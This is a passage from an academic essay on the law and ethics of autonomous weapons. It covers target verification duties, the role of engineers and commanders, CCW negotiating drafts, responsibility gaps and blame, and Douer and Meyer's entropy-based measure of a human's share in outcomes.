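Many lawyers object to counting design as a form of control because designers decide what kinds of thing a weapon may attack, while the law of war concerns the particular thing it is about to hit. An engineer who sets a threshold knowing that one wheeled tractor in fifty will score above it has made a decision about wheeled tractors in general, but not about the tractor in a particular farmyard. Even if the builders knew every error rate and the munition worked exactly as they intended, someone could still ask whether that tractor was a lawful target when the weapon attacked it.

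### The duty to verify

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to "do everything feasible to ..." are military objectives and that no other rule of the Protocol protects them. Lawyers call this duty target verification, and it also binds states as customary law.

Sari argues that the duty concerns the particular person or object that the attacker will strike. A crew can know that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives without knowing whether the shape on their screen is a rocket launcher or a lorry. He finds the same focus on the individual objective in drafts going back to 1958, in national manuals and in the judgments of war crimes courts. In the *Strugar* case, about the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target, not just a claim that enemy forces might have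 been inside the walls, and found none. In the case of Dragomir Milošević, the appeal judges refused to treat the character of a whole zone as proof that attacks within it were lawful.

The defendants in those cases relied on much weaker evidence than a target profile provides. The possible presence of soldiers somewhere in a town is very weak evidence about one house, whereas a close match with the shape of a howitzer can be strong evidence about one vehicle. Soldiers also routinely reason from classes, as when they fire on a tank because they recognise it as a tank. The duty allows this, but it requires the attacker to do what is feasible to establish that the particular object belongs to the class, and to notice anything about it that changes whether it may be attacked.

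Sari divides verification into four parts. The attacker has to gather information about the object and its surroundings, judge how reliable that information is, decide whether the object is legally a military objective, and confirm that the object about to be struck is the one already assessed, which he calls "individuation". In a planned NATO attack, staff at headquarters do most of the verification, and the crew confirm the target just before they fire.

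### What the builders can do in advance

Legal characterisation is the easiest part of the decision to settle early. Government lawyers can decide years ahead that an enemy army's self-propelled guns are lawful targets, and Sari treats this part as complete before launch, both for the radar-hunting Harpy and for a bomb that searches for vehicles by their appearance. That is nearly right for the guns, but an object is a military objective only if destroying it offers a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. A gun that the commander's own troops captured an hour ago still matches the target profile, although destroying it would no longer offer that advantage. Sari cites the legal scholar Frits Kalshoven's point that this requirement stops commanders from relying on abstract categories alone.

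The builders can do less about gathering information. By choosing an infrared camera and a small radar, they decide what kinds of thing the munition can and can't detect. It can't detect, for example, whether there are patients in the building beside the gun. But there is no information about any particular vehicle until the munition flies over it.

The builders chose the classifier's threshold and measured its error rates on test pictures, but the attacker still has to judge how reliable the evidence is about one particular object. Sari notes that the first precaution listed in the American law of war manual is a review of the accuracy and reliability of information about the potential target. A manual by experts on air and missile warfare adds that attackers should allow for enemy disinformation.

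He says that the Harpy performs part of this task itself when it compares a signal with its library. That overstates what machines of this kind do. The comparison produces a score, which can be interpreted as it was in testing only if the surroundings resemble the test conditions. A headquarters analyst might notice that tractors in this valley have tracks, or suspect that an enemy has put up a fake gun made of plywood, but the invented munition can't do either.

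Engineers cannot confirm the target in advance, because there is no particular object to confirm. They can only give the weapon a procedure for doing so. Little can go wrong with that procedure when a Harpy searches for a known radar signal. The task is harder for the vehicle-hunting bomb, because it has to recognize a vehicle by its appearance and then track that same vehicle until impact. Sari adds that if the bomb's software kept adjusting the features it uses for recognition on its own, it would be harder to distinguish applying a legal decision from making a new one.

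He concludes that nobody can complete the duty of verification when activating an autonomous weapon, so some of it is always left to the weapon.

### Do engineers plan or decide upon attacks?

The people who write target profiles may have no duty to verify targets. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, Switzerland and Austria thought such duties could realistically bind only senior commanders. Sari reports that most states have since taken a wider view. The British manual extends responsibility from commanders-in-chief to "single soldiers opening fire on their own initiative", depending on whether the person "has any discretion in the way the attack is carried out".

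Read literally, the British test seems to include the engineer. She had discretion over the threshold, and the threshold affected the strike on the farmyard more than most soldiers' decisions affect an attack. The test doesn't mention rank or uniform, so it doesn't matter that she works for a contractor.

But the test refers to *the* attack, and when she chose 0.80 there was no attack for her to plan. Engineers who design a shell's fuse also settle how the shell will explode, and nobody calls them planners of each bombardment. The comparison is imperfect because a fuse doesn't choose what the shell hits. The wording of the duty is a better reason to leave her out. She would have to do everything feasible to verify the objective, but two years before the strike, when she knew nothing of the farm or even of the war, nothing was feasible, so she could meet the duty without verifying anything.

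An engineer's position changes as her work gets closer to the attack. Suppose the army photographs a valley on Monday. On Tuesday she retrains the classifier on those pictures and raises its threshold to suit the valley, and on Wednesday the commander launches the munition. She now has information about the target area, discretion over how the munition will behave there, and a particular operation in mind. It would be hard to deny that she helped plan it. The same goes for a technician who adds a newly identified radar to the Harpy's library the night before a mission.

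For earlier work, the law relies mainly on the engineer's government, which must review a new weapon before adopting it. According to the ICRC, reviewers must be able to understand and predict how an autonomous weapon will behave in its normal or expected use. The state must also repeat the review if a modification, or further machine learning, changes how the weapon selects or attacks targets. Reviewers can reject a weapon or restrict its use to deserts, but they assess expected uses in general, so they know no more about the farmyard than the engineer does.

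In Sari's account, the operator fixes the target categories and the level of certainty before launch. With the hypothetical munition, the builders fixed both, and the commander can at most switch a class off. She has the duty to verify targets but can't change the level of certainty, which was set by an engineer who probably doesn't have that duty. Whether the engineer could be guilty of a crime is a separate question, with different tests.

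### Tying one's hands

In *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* (2016), Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti make the more radical argument that the law forbids anyone, even a commander, to settle these matters in advance. They draw on administrative law, under which an official must use the discretion a statute gives her. She may not "fetter" it by adopting a rigid rule and refusing to consider whether a particular case is an exception.

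A licensing officer who grants street-trading permits may adopt a policy of refusing them near schools. But if a man applies to sell umbrellas near a school that closed last year, she has to consider his application, and a court may overturn her decision if she cites only the policy. Lieblich and Benvenisti treat attacks as exercises of public power that require the same continuing attention to individual cases. Any discretion that went into an autonomous weapon's software was exercised before the case arose, so they conclude that such weapons are unlawful.

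Defenders can reply that adopting a policy is itself an exercise of discretion, as the licensing example shows. But officials may have policies only as long as they will listen to reasons for an exception. An officer who tells her soldiers to fire on armoured vehicles crossing a bridge can meet that condition if they can wake her when something unexpected happens. The battery commander can't meet it, because there is no way to learn of an exception or act on it once the munition is in the air.

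Nobody can recall an ordinary artillery shell after firing it either, so the law can't require an attacker to keep her discretion until the moment of impact. The gunner gives up that discretion perhaps half a minute before the shell lands, and the battery commander up to forty minutes before. The length of time matters, but the larger difference is what people considered before firing. The gunner's superiors chose a place to hit because of something they believed was there, whereas the commander chose an area to search, and no one considers the particular vehicle that is attacked.

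The argument also matters more where exceptions are more likely. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles leaves no time to reconsider a target, but an object flying at the ship at twice the speed of sound is very unlikely to be harmless. Air defence still has exceptions, as the shooting down of the Tornado shows. In a farming valley, exceptions such as tractors are common, and a rule that nobody can reconsider will regularly produce strikes that anyone would have called off.

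In a 2016 paper that Sari cites, Richard Moyes reaches a similar conclusion from the wording of the Protocol. He argues that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" refers to people, so people must apply their legal judgment to an attack on a specific military objective at a specific time. He writes that programming a machine to make that judgment would be "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law".

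In *The Ethical and Legal Case Against Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2018), Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini make a broader case based on the duties of commanders and operators, the rights of the people attacked, and the likely effects of these weapons on peace. They argue that the three support one another and together justify keeping meaningful human control over all weapons. This breadth helps opponents of autonomous weapons, because a weapon that became better than soldiers at recognising guns would weaken the worry about unlawful strikes but not the other two arguments. However, someone who accepts only the legal argument may not be persuaded to keep a human in control of a very accurate weapon.

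An attack is disproportionate, and so unlawful, if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the military advantage. Amoroso (2020) argues that planners can settle this calculation in advance only for weapons that don't loiter and that carry out a planned attack on a target already chosen. Of the two identical guns in the commander's box, destroying the one in the open field might harm nobody, while destroying the one in the clinic yard might kill a dozen patients. Nobody can weigh those deaths without knowing which gun the munition will attack.

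Sari agrees about the timing and sees three ways to deal with it. The weapon could send its sensor data to a person, who would judge the civilian harm. This is possible but slow, and speed is one of the reasons for using the weapon. The software itself could weigh civilian lives against military advantage, but almost everyone agrees that present systems can't. Or the builders could program the weapon to break off whenever it detects civilians or civilian property at risk.

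Designing the munition to break off an attack would meet some of the law's requirements without the machine having to weigh anything. But Sari points out that avoiding harm to civilian objects is harder than avoiding harm to civilians. In the valley, a barn, a fence or a field of wheat stands beside almost every place where a crew could hide a gun. If the builders made the munition break off for all of these, it would hardly ever attack. If they made it break off only for inhabited buildings, they would be deciding in advance how much civilian property may be destroyed to hit a gun.

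### What is feasible

The law requires attackers to do what is "feasible", and people who defend advance decisions rely on that word. The ICRC's 1973 draft offered states two versions of the duty. In one, attackers "shall ensure" that they had duly identified their objectives, and in the other they would take all reasonable steps to ensure it. Sari recounts that the British delegation thought the first implied an unrealistic absolute obligation, and that Belgium's delegates wanted a duty about the means attackers use rather than the result. States settled on "everything feasible", which they understand as whatever is practically possible, taking account of humanitarian and military considerations. The military considerations can include the danger to soldiers who would have to go and look, and competing demands on reconnaissance aircraft.

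Suppose that enemy guns in the valley are shelling the battery commander's troops, and no camera drone survives there for more than a minute. She studies yesterday's photographs, asks a local about the harvest, reads the test report, picks an hour when the farmers are indoors, and launches. She may well have done everything feasible, even though she never saw the vehicle her munition struck. The same rule lets an army shell a hidden battery using intelligence several hours old.

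In the ICRC's view, however, using an autonomous weapon doesn't excuse an attacker from precautions, such as verifying the target, that would have been feasible with another weapon. If there is a drone with a camera in the next truck and it can survive over the valley, the law may require the commander to use it to check the target, even though the munition itself has no video link.

The ICRC also holds that features such as a self-deactivation mechanism or a sensor-based fuse don't by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions. The same presumably applies to a good threshold or a rule for breaking off an attack. The commander can consider these features when she compares weapons, and the duty may require her to choose the one she can switch off in flight. The engineers therefore affect which precautions are feasible for her, but they can't perform the duty for her.

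Attackers must also keep collecting information during the attack, as far as feasible, and do everything feasible to cancel it if the target turns out not to be a military objective. The ICRC wants builders to let the user monitor an autonomous weapon and deactivate it in time. If that isn't possible, it asks for a reliable self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism with a backup. The invented munition destroys itself after forty minutes, which limits how long the commander's information has to stay accurate but doesn't help if the refugees arrive in the tenth minute.

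### Whether a person has to do the checking

Sari's four parts of verification can also support the defenders. They show that verification takes more than a decision about a class, but not that a person must do the rest. Sari finds nothing in the article that reserves the checking to humans, and he cites other lawyers who agree. Tim McFarland sees no explicit requirement that a person, rather than software, complete particular steps of targeting. William Boothby describes the rule as "agnostic" about who or what performs the precautions. Marco Sassòli holds that planners may be far from an attack in time and distance, as long as they define the parameters by which the machine attacks and make sure it has the information it needs to apply them.

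Lawful parameters are not enough to meet Sassòli's condition, because the munition must also have the information it needs. The commander sets it to attack self-propelled guns, but its camera can't always distinguish guns from tractors, and it has no information about the clinic. It may have all the information it needs over the desert, but if she sends it over the valley, she has not met the condition.

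Almost everyone in the debate accepts that the law imposes its duties on people and states, not on machines. The disagreement is about whether a person can perform a duty by means of a machine. People often do, as when a soldier checks a target with a thermal sight. But the soldier decides after seeing what the sight shows, whereas the munition gives nobody any information to decide with. If the munition performs the last part of verification, it does so only in the sense that a smoke alarm checks for fire, where the person who installed the alarm relies on having chosen a suitable one.

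Even if Sari is right about the law, his argument doesn't show that a strike was under human control. He allows the weapon to complete the verification, so an attack could be lawful without any human confirming its target. Someone who thinks control requires that confirmation will say the legal standard is too low.

### Judging every possible strike

The ICRC draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. It holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate this to a machine. Since nobody intervenes after activation, the user must do this at activation. She must ensure that "any and all possible strikes" will be lawful, whoever or whatever triggers them, everywhere the weapon operates and for as long as it is active. She must also allow for reasonably foreseeable changes between activation and strike.

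For the battery commander, this means asking what could score 0.80 anywhere in nine square kilometres during the next forty minutes. She might be able to answer if an enemy column were crossing an empty desert, but she can't in the valley. According to the ICRC, launching would be an indiscriminate attack, which the law prohibits, if she could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger strikes, or if she didn't know whether anything besides enemy vehicles could trigger one.

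The last rule makes the builders' knowledge important. The test report doesn't cover crawler tractors, so the commander doesn't know whether they will set off the munition. On the ICRC's reading, this gap is enough to make a launch over the valley unlawful, even if the munition happens to hit a gun. She has to understand the sensors, the definition of the target profile, and how weather or enemy deception might affect them. If the builders withhold this information or never collect it, she can't lawfully use the munition in most places.

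Sari thinks the ICRC's position is unstable. If only a human may verify the target, and verification concerns the particular object, then no human can verify the target when the weapon is activated, because there is no particular object yet. So either no autonomous weapon can be lawful, which the ICRC and most states deny, or machines may do some of the verifying. He considers the first view coherent, and names Lieblich and Benvenisti among those who accept it, but prefers the second.

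The ICRC could answer that a commander can make a judgment that covers the particular gun without knowing which one the munition will hit. She would need to know that everything in the target area that can trigger the munition is an enemy gun, and that destroying any of them would endanger no civilians. Sari could insist that the law requires an examination of that one gun, but it is hard to see what this would add if she really knew all this.

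Engineers can't make a judgment about everything a weapon might attack in an area, because that requires knowledge of the area close to the time of the attack. They know what kind of object the weapon will attack but not what will be there, much as someone can know what coins look like without having seen what is in a particular jar. A decision about a class might replace a decision about a particular target, but only if the commander has good knowledge of a small, well-observed area. When farmers and refugees are moving through the area, the commander will seldom know enough.

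The demand to ensure that every possible strike is lawful may also be too strict, if the ICRC means it literally. In the 1970s, states rejected the words "shall ensure" for the duty of verification, and no weapon can guarantee that it will never strike the wrong thing. The ICRC can reply that it derives the demand partly from the ban on attacking civilians, which isn't limited to what is feasible. It also asks users to account only for reasonably foreseeable changes. Even on a milder reading, the demand leads to the limits that the ICRC recommends, such as small areas, short durations and an absence of civilians. William Boothby, who is more willing than the ICRC to let machines take precautions, also thought it unlikely that autonomous attack decisions would comply with the law in the foreseeable future, except in unusual places without civilians.

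### What governments have written about the design stage

Governments have tried to negotiate text on how design relates to control. In December 2025, their group under the CCW, the GGE on LAWS (lethal autonomous weapons systems), was still working from a draft by its chair. The draft's definition says that a weapon can still count as autonomous if a human operator sets "the parameters of the target(s)". Under that definition, choosing "self-propelled guns" in advance doesn't make the munition any less autonomous.

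Elsewhere, however, the draft lists limits on the types of target among the measures states should use to ensure "context-appropriate human judgement and control", along with limits on duration, area and the number of attacks. This is consistent with letting a weapon choose its own targets within a class, because people can still control it partly by keeping the class narrow. But limiting the class is only one of several measures, and the draft links it to whether "those responsible for their use" can anticipate and control the weapon's effects. That wording suggests commanders rather than engineers, although engineers' choices affect what commanders can anticipate.

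The draft did mention the builders' work more directly. States were to take all its prohibitions, requirements and measures into account in "the design, development, and use" of these weapons. They were also to ensure human judgment and control "across the lifecycle", test the weapons in realistic simulations, and reduce unintended bias in data sets. The clause on design used "must", but the measures for control and the lifecycle provisions used "should", so most of this was advice. The draft also did not explain what human control in the design phase would consist of, or whether a lot of control in that phase could make up for very little at launch.

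The definition had changed again by June 2026. In the new version, quoted by Sari, a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human "designs, programmes or otherwise determines" a set of potential targets. It doesn't count as autonomous if the people responsible for the attack pick out the "specific target or group of targets". This is as close as the drafts come to answering the question about design. Whoever makes the choice, the weapon still selects the targets unless a human has chosen the particular target rather than just a class.

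The word "group" makes the line less clear. If the commander sends the munition against a column of howitzers that she sees on a live video feed, she has arguably determined a specific group of targets, so the munition isn't an autonomous weapon on that occasion. If she sends the same munition over the valley an hour later, it is an autonomous weapon. Whether a weapon counts as autonomous would therefore depend on how somebody uses it as well as how engineers built it, and the engineers couldn't know when building it which rules would apply.

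One reason for the repeated redrafting is that delegates used "identify" to mean very different things. A 2025 background paper by the chair lists several meanings, including identifying targets during development, before anyone activates the weapon; matching an object the weapon meets to a preprogrammed type; and recognising a target that somebody has already chosen. In the first sense, engineers do identify targets. Sari would drop the verb and define the weapons as those that select and engage targets, so that the debate could turn to which parts of selection people have done and which they have left to the machine.

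According to the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the chair's July 2026 draft of the final report still contained four specific measures for human judgment and control. It also required testing in realistic and variable conditions, and adequately predictable and reliable functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets. But it dropped the December clause restricting the weapons to "military objects", which the ICRC had understood as a limit to targets that are military by nature. In that respect, the July draft already placed fewer limits on the people who choose target classes.

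The UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2026), lists a revised draft from 3 September, the day before the session ended. The experts then adopted the final report by consensus, according to the chair of a later meeting (United Nations, 2026). The report affirms the need for human control and judgment but, according to Human Rights Watch, no longer refers to design and development. That would remove the December sentence telling states to take the rules into account when they design these weapons. Governments therefore agreed that people must have control without agreeing whether the builders' decisions are part of it.

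The United States puts more weight on design than most states. The Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive leaves that judgment to commanders and operators rather than designers, but it doesn't require anyone to judge each target. According to a Reuters report on ThePrint, Russia and the United States are among the states that oppose new binding rules because they think existing law is enough.

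Turkey joined the consensus on the final report with reservations. According to the UN transcript, its delegate said the agreed elements created no new legal obligations and left open what kind of instrument might follow. Turkey also doesn't think control has to be constant or direct at every phase, so it could accept a weapon that people control mainly through its design and launch.

The ICRC wanted the July text to be a basis for negotiating a treaty in 2027. It called the requirements on testing and predictability essential to making human control meaningful. It also asked states to add its proposed ban on weapons that target people and its proposed rule limiting targets to military objectives by nature, both of which would restrict the choice of target class. The ICRC says a decision about a class can't replace the user's judgment, but it considers some class decisions too dangerous for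 any user's judgment to make up for.

The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF, 2026) counted more than 40 states in favour of negotiating a treaty on the basis of the chair's draft when the March session opened, and more than 70 when it closed a week later. The ICRC urged states to launch those negotiations at the existing treaty's review conference in November 2026. Whoever drafts a new treaty could still restore the sentence about design.

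## How responsibility is spread across many people

If the many people who build an autonomous weapon share control over it, they presumably also share responsibility when it attacks the wrong target. Suppose the weapon kills a farmer on a crawler tractor, and investigators interview four people who had a part in it.

The labeller recalls that every tracked vehicle in her pictures was military. She saw nothing odd in that, since she didn't know the work was for a weapon. The engineer had covered up parts of the test pictures and found that the scores depended heavily on tracks. She assumed that the training pictures included tracked farm machinery, because the army's requirement asked for typical civilian vehicles. The army's programme manager had approved the munition for use in the valley's region, but nobody had told him about the tracks. The commander had watched crawler tractors drive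 past her position all week, but she thought the munition recognised guns by their barrels.

Anyone who knew all four things could have predicted the strike, but each of these people knew only one. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980). He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

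Investigators often can't find out who did what. In this case they have, but it is still hard to say who is responsible. The labeller's work was accurate. The engineer should have written down what she found, the manager should have asked whether the training pictures suited the new region, and the commander should have asked how the munition recognises a gun. It seems unfair to hold any of these three responsible for a death because of an ordinary lapse.

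Dividing the blame among the people involved doesn't help much, because the total amount of responsibility isn't fixed. Two people who push an occupied car off a cliff are each fully responsible for the killing. But if four people each make an excusable mistake, there may be very little blame to assign, however bad the outcome.

Somebody also arranged the work so that no one person knew all four facts. The contractor chose not to tell the labellers what the pictures were for, and the army didn't require anyone to consult the engineers before approving a new region. The people who made those arrangements may be more responsible than the four who worked within them. *The Accountability Surface of Militaries Using Automated Technologies*, a brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, proposes asking whether using a technology will make people in the organisation more or less answerable for harm.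 Hiring labellers under a vague job description makes people there less answerable, even if a soldier approves every strike.

### When nobody is responsible even in part

If the four had met the week before the launch and compared notes, they would have seen the danger, so somebody could have prevented the death. The only difficulty is deciding who should have. A responsibility gap is a different problem, which arises when the people involved could not have foreseen or prevented the harm even by pooling everything they knew, so it would be unfair to hold any of them responsible at all.

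In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does because one of them can predict and control it. He argued that this stops being true of a learning machine that keeps changing its own rules while people are using it. Society would then have to give up such machines or accept that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of the harm they do.

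In *Killer Robots* (2007), Robert Sparrow considers who would be responsible if an autonomous aircraft bombed enemy soldiers who had clearly surrendered, and did so for reasons of its own rather than because of a fault. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could choose badly, and Sparrow thinks that the more it chooses for itself, the less sense it makes to blame them, much as we stop blaming parents for what their grown children do. The commander didn't order the attack and couldn't have predicted it. The machine can't suffer, so punishing it would be pointless. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths.

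The invented munition fits these arguments poorly because it stops learning before it leaves the factory and has no reasons of its own. Something like a responsibility gap can still arise. Suppose the curators included thousands of buses in the training data, the testers found almost no errors on buses, and the munition later attacks a bus because of an odd pattern of shadows on its roof. Everyone did careful work, and nobody could have predicted that strike.

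Robillard would call this an accident that any weapon can cause, and for a single bus that seems right. Sparrow could reply that a weapon which regularly kills people in ways nobody can answer for is worse than one that occasionally breaks down. But if the strikes are regular, testers can estimate how often they happen, and then somebody has accepted that rate. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Seumas Miller (2025) similarly argues that leaders who knew, or should have known, that a weapon's behaviour was unpredictable but deployed it anyway are morally responsible for the unjust harm that follows. He holds that designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility.

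Holding the engineer and the army responsible for taking the risk that the weapon would attack a bus closes much of the gap in responsibility. It is less clear that they are responsible for the attack on a particular bus in the way a soldier who had fired at it would be. This will not satisfy someone who thinks a person must decide on every death in war.

### Blaming whoever was closest

People usually find someone to blame for an accident. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame tends to fall on the nearest operator, even one who had little control over what an automated system did. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the moral and legal blame for an accident and so protects the technology's reputation.

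Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the feedwater, and the reactor shut down as planned. Then a relief valve opened and jammed, and the cooling water drained out. Water from the backup system could not get through because somebody had left valves closed after a routine test two days earlier. No indicator in the control room showed this.

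The control room also had no direct gauge for the water level. The operators had to infer it from the level in a different tank, which stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she argues that this account left out the people who had designed the control room, the managers who had known for weeks about the clogging and kept the reactor running, and the regulators who paid little attention to valve maintenance. The presidential commission described systemic problems, but it also wrote that the equipment was good enough that the accident would have been minor without human failures.

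The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were in a similar position, since they acted on an on-screen label based on criteria somebody else had set. The battery commander could be in that position too. Her name is on the launch order, and military doctrine also suggests that she is responsible. Australian doctrine, which Adam Hepworth and colleagues quote in a 2026 chapter also called *Meaningful human command*, lists responsibility, authority and accountability as things a commander has. But she has no authority over the threshold or the training pictures, and she cannot stop the munition in flight.

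The commander would deserve some of the blame, however. The operators at Three Mile Island had to react to an emergency in the middle of the night, whereas she had some time to think before she sent the munition to a valley she knew was full of tractors. Elish's cases can't show how often blame is misplaced this way, because she chose famous accidents that illustrate it. They do show how a system's design can put one person in a position to make the last mistake, and how reporters can then blame that person before investigators have looked at anyone else.

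### Whom people blame in experiments

Researchers test this more systematically with survey experiments. They usually give people a short story about a strike that goes wrong, vary one detail between groups, such as whether a human or a machine made the decision, and ask who is to blame.

James Igoe Walsh's *Political Accountability and Autonomous Weapons* (2015) tested whether autonomous weapons would let leaders escape blame for failed missions and civilian deaths. Respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, but they also assigned responsibility to the people who had designed and programmed it.

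In *AI in the Sky* (2019), Bertram Malle and colleagues asked people to judge a decision about a strike on a terrorist compound. Launching the strike would put a child's life at risk, and cancelling it would risk a terrorist attack. The decision-maker was a human drone pilot, an AI or an autonomous drone. Of the respondents, 72% were comfortable making moral judgments about the AI and 51% about the drone. More than 80% of those people thought the strike should go ahead, whoever was deciding. But they blamed humans and machines differently for launching or cancelling it, apparently because they assumed that a human pilot was acting within a chain of command. The study compared decision-makers, so it provides little evidence about how people judge those who built the machines.

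In *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), Markus Kneer and Markus Christen presented people in the United States, Japan and Germany with Sparrow's example of an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. Many were willing to hold the weapon itself morally responsible, and they partly excused the humans who had worked with it. This contrasts with Walsh's result, in which blame spread to more people. One possible explanation is that participants in Kneer and Christen's study could blame the weapon, and so may have blamed its makers less.

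In three studies outside the military, Meier, Wylie and Laham (*Who's to Blame?*, 2025) examined how people assign blame when humans and machines act together. People blamed whichever agent had broken a norm, and blamed machines no differently from humans. In the last study, the more they blamed one agent, the less they blamed the other. If people judge weapons the same way, an army that talks about what its munition "decided" could draw blame away from the engineer and the commander, whether or not it means to.

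In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three survey experiments on a representative sample of the American public. They varied how autonomous the system was and measured, among other things, how much people blamed drone operators when a mistake killed civilians. That is a good way to test Elish's idea, but a question about operators doesn't measure how much people would have blamed a programmer.

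People's views also depend on the facts they assume. *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), an experiment with 999 Americans, found that attitudes to autonomous weapons depended significantly on whether people believed these weapons made more errors than human-operated ones. Opinions about who is to blame may depend just as much on whether people are told that the builders knew about a fault.

These experiments help predict whom the press, voters and perhaps juries will blame after a strike, which affects how careful builders and commanders are likely to be. They can't settle who is responsible, because even if most people blamed a machine, it still couldn't have known better, apologise or pay compensation. Respondents are also given the relevant facts in a few sentences, whereas after a real strike people first have to discover what the labeller, the engineer, the manager and the commander each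 knew.

### Measuring the human share

In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, the engineers Douer and Meyer (2018) try to measure a person's share in an outcome directly. They consider a weapon that classifies objects and a human who makes the final decision to attack or hold back. They ask how much of the result comes from the human and couldn't have been predicted from the software's classification alone.

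They use entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If an outcome has several possible values with probabilities p, its entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p,

measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0. Let Y be the software's verdict on an object and Z what finally happens to it, attack or no attack. The human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z),

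where H(Z | Y) is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once the verdict is known. If the human always follows the software, nothing remains and the share is 0. If the human ignores it, the verdict gives no information about the outcome and the share is 1.

Suppose 20% of the objects are real targets and a wrong attack is two-thirds as bad as a missed target, as in Douer and Meyer's main example. Suppose too that the software is twice as good as the human at telling targets from non-targets, meaning that the average target and the average non-target are two standard deviations apart for the software and one for the human. For 1,000 objects, the model's equations then give roughly these results.

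| | Human attacks | Human holds back | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software says "target" | 178 | 15 | 193 |
| Software says "not a target" | 7 | 800 | 807 |
| Total | 185 | 815 | 1,000 |

Before anyone sees the software's verdict, the chance of an attack is 0.185, so

H(Z) = −0.185 log₂ 0.185 − 0.815 log₂ 0.815 ≈ 0.691 bits.

When the software says "target", the human attacks 92% of the time, which leaves 0.394 bits of uncertainty. When it says "not a target", the human attacks less than 1% of the time, which leaves 0.072 bits. Weighting these by how often each verdict occurs gives

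H(Z | Y) ≈ 0.193 × 0.394 + 0.807 × 0.072 ≈ 0.134 bits.

The human share is therefore 0.134 divided by 0.691, or about 19%, even though the human makes every final decision. Douer and Meyer find that the share is close to zero when the software is more than three times as good as the human. The share is the same whether the human must approve an attack or can only stop it, because the flow of information doesn't change. They conclude that demanding a human "in the loop" can be misleading, because a person may have to make the decision without having much influence on the result.

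These figures are for a rational human who knows exactly how good the software is, and they leave out time pressure. The result gives strong reason to doubt that adding an approval button would make the munition acceptable.

The model doesn't show that the other 81% belongs to the designers, because the measure counts only what the human adds beyond the software's verdict. If the software and a careful officer were both always right, they would always agree, and the officer's share would be zero even though she would have made the same decisions alone. Much of the 81% could be agreement of this kind.

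The designers' choices also barely appear in the calculation. Designers set the threshold and decide how bad each kind of mistake is, and these numbers stay the same for every object. A constant has zero entropy, so a method that traces variation attributes the differences in the software's classifications to the objects. It gives no share to the engineer who chose 0.80, although a different threshold would have changed many of the outcomes. Recalculating everything with a threshold of 0.85 and comparing the results would better measure the engineer's influence.

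One of the model's results makes it especially hard to treat the remainder as the designers' moral responsibility. When designers and users disagree about how bad a wrong attack is, a rational user relies less on the software. In one example, where the software is three times as good as the human, the human share rises from under 10% to between 40% and 50% if the designers' and users' attack criteria differ by a factor of more than ten. An engineer who chose a reckless threshold could therefore increase the user's share. That would be absurd in a measure of blame, but Douer and Meyer mean the share as a measure of causal contribution, averaged over many decisions.

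The formula gives the battery commander zero responsibility because nobody decides anything after the software classifies an object. But she chose the valley and the hour. The model treats the share of real targets as a property of the environment, although in her case it depends partly on the area she chose.

### Responsibility that people share

Miller starts instead with people who cooperate. In his example, a soldier reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. A drone films him, analysts judge from the pictures that the report is correct, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller calls this a joint action. Each person intentionally does his or her own part, correctly believing that the parts together will achieve an end they all share, and each has that end only because the others do. Each is then individually responsible for his or her own part and, jointly with the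 others, for the killing.

On this account, responsibility doesn't shrink as more people join in. The analysts took part in the killing by looking at the pictures, so they can't excuse themselves by saying that was all they did. Miller calls actions like theirs, which aim at knowledge, "epistemic", and actions such as firing "kinetic". Much of what the munition's builders do is epistemic, since labelling and testing are ways of finding out how a gun appears in sensor data.

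But it isn't clear that they act jointly with the commander. The labeller doesn't, because she didn't know she was helping to build a weapon and so couldn't share the aim of destroying guns. The engineer did share that aim, but she and the commander have never met and neither knows much about what the other is doing, whereas Miller's analyst and operator depend on each other in the same few minutes. Any aim they shared was to destroy guns, not to kill a farmer, so their responsibility for his death depends on what they knew or should have known, which may be little because the four facts were scattered.

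Miller proposes changing what people are supposed to know. Institutions can create roles with new duties, making whoever takes the role responsible for things that were previously nobody's job. The army could make one officer responsible for checking, before approving any new region, that the training pictures include the vehicles people drive there. If the officer doesn't check and a crawler tractor gets hit, the officer has failed in a clear duty. Requiring the check closes the responsibility gap and also makes such a strike less likely.

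He would go further for very bad outcomes that many people could have avoided together. He thinks a court could hold the institution or unit criminally liable based on its members' joint responsibility, with the commander facing a heavier penalty than subordinates. The responsible group could include people who failed to stop or report others. Whether an individual builder could be guilty of a crime depends on criminal law's own tests.

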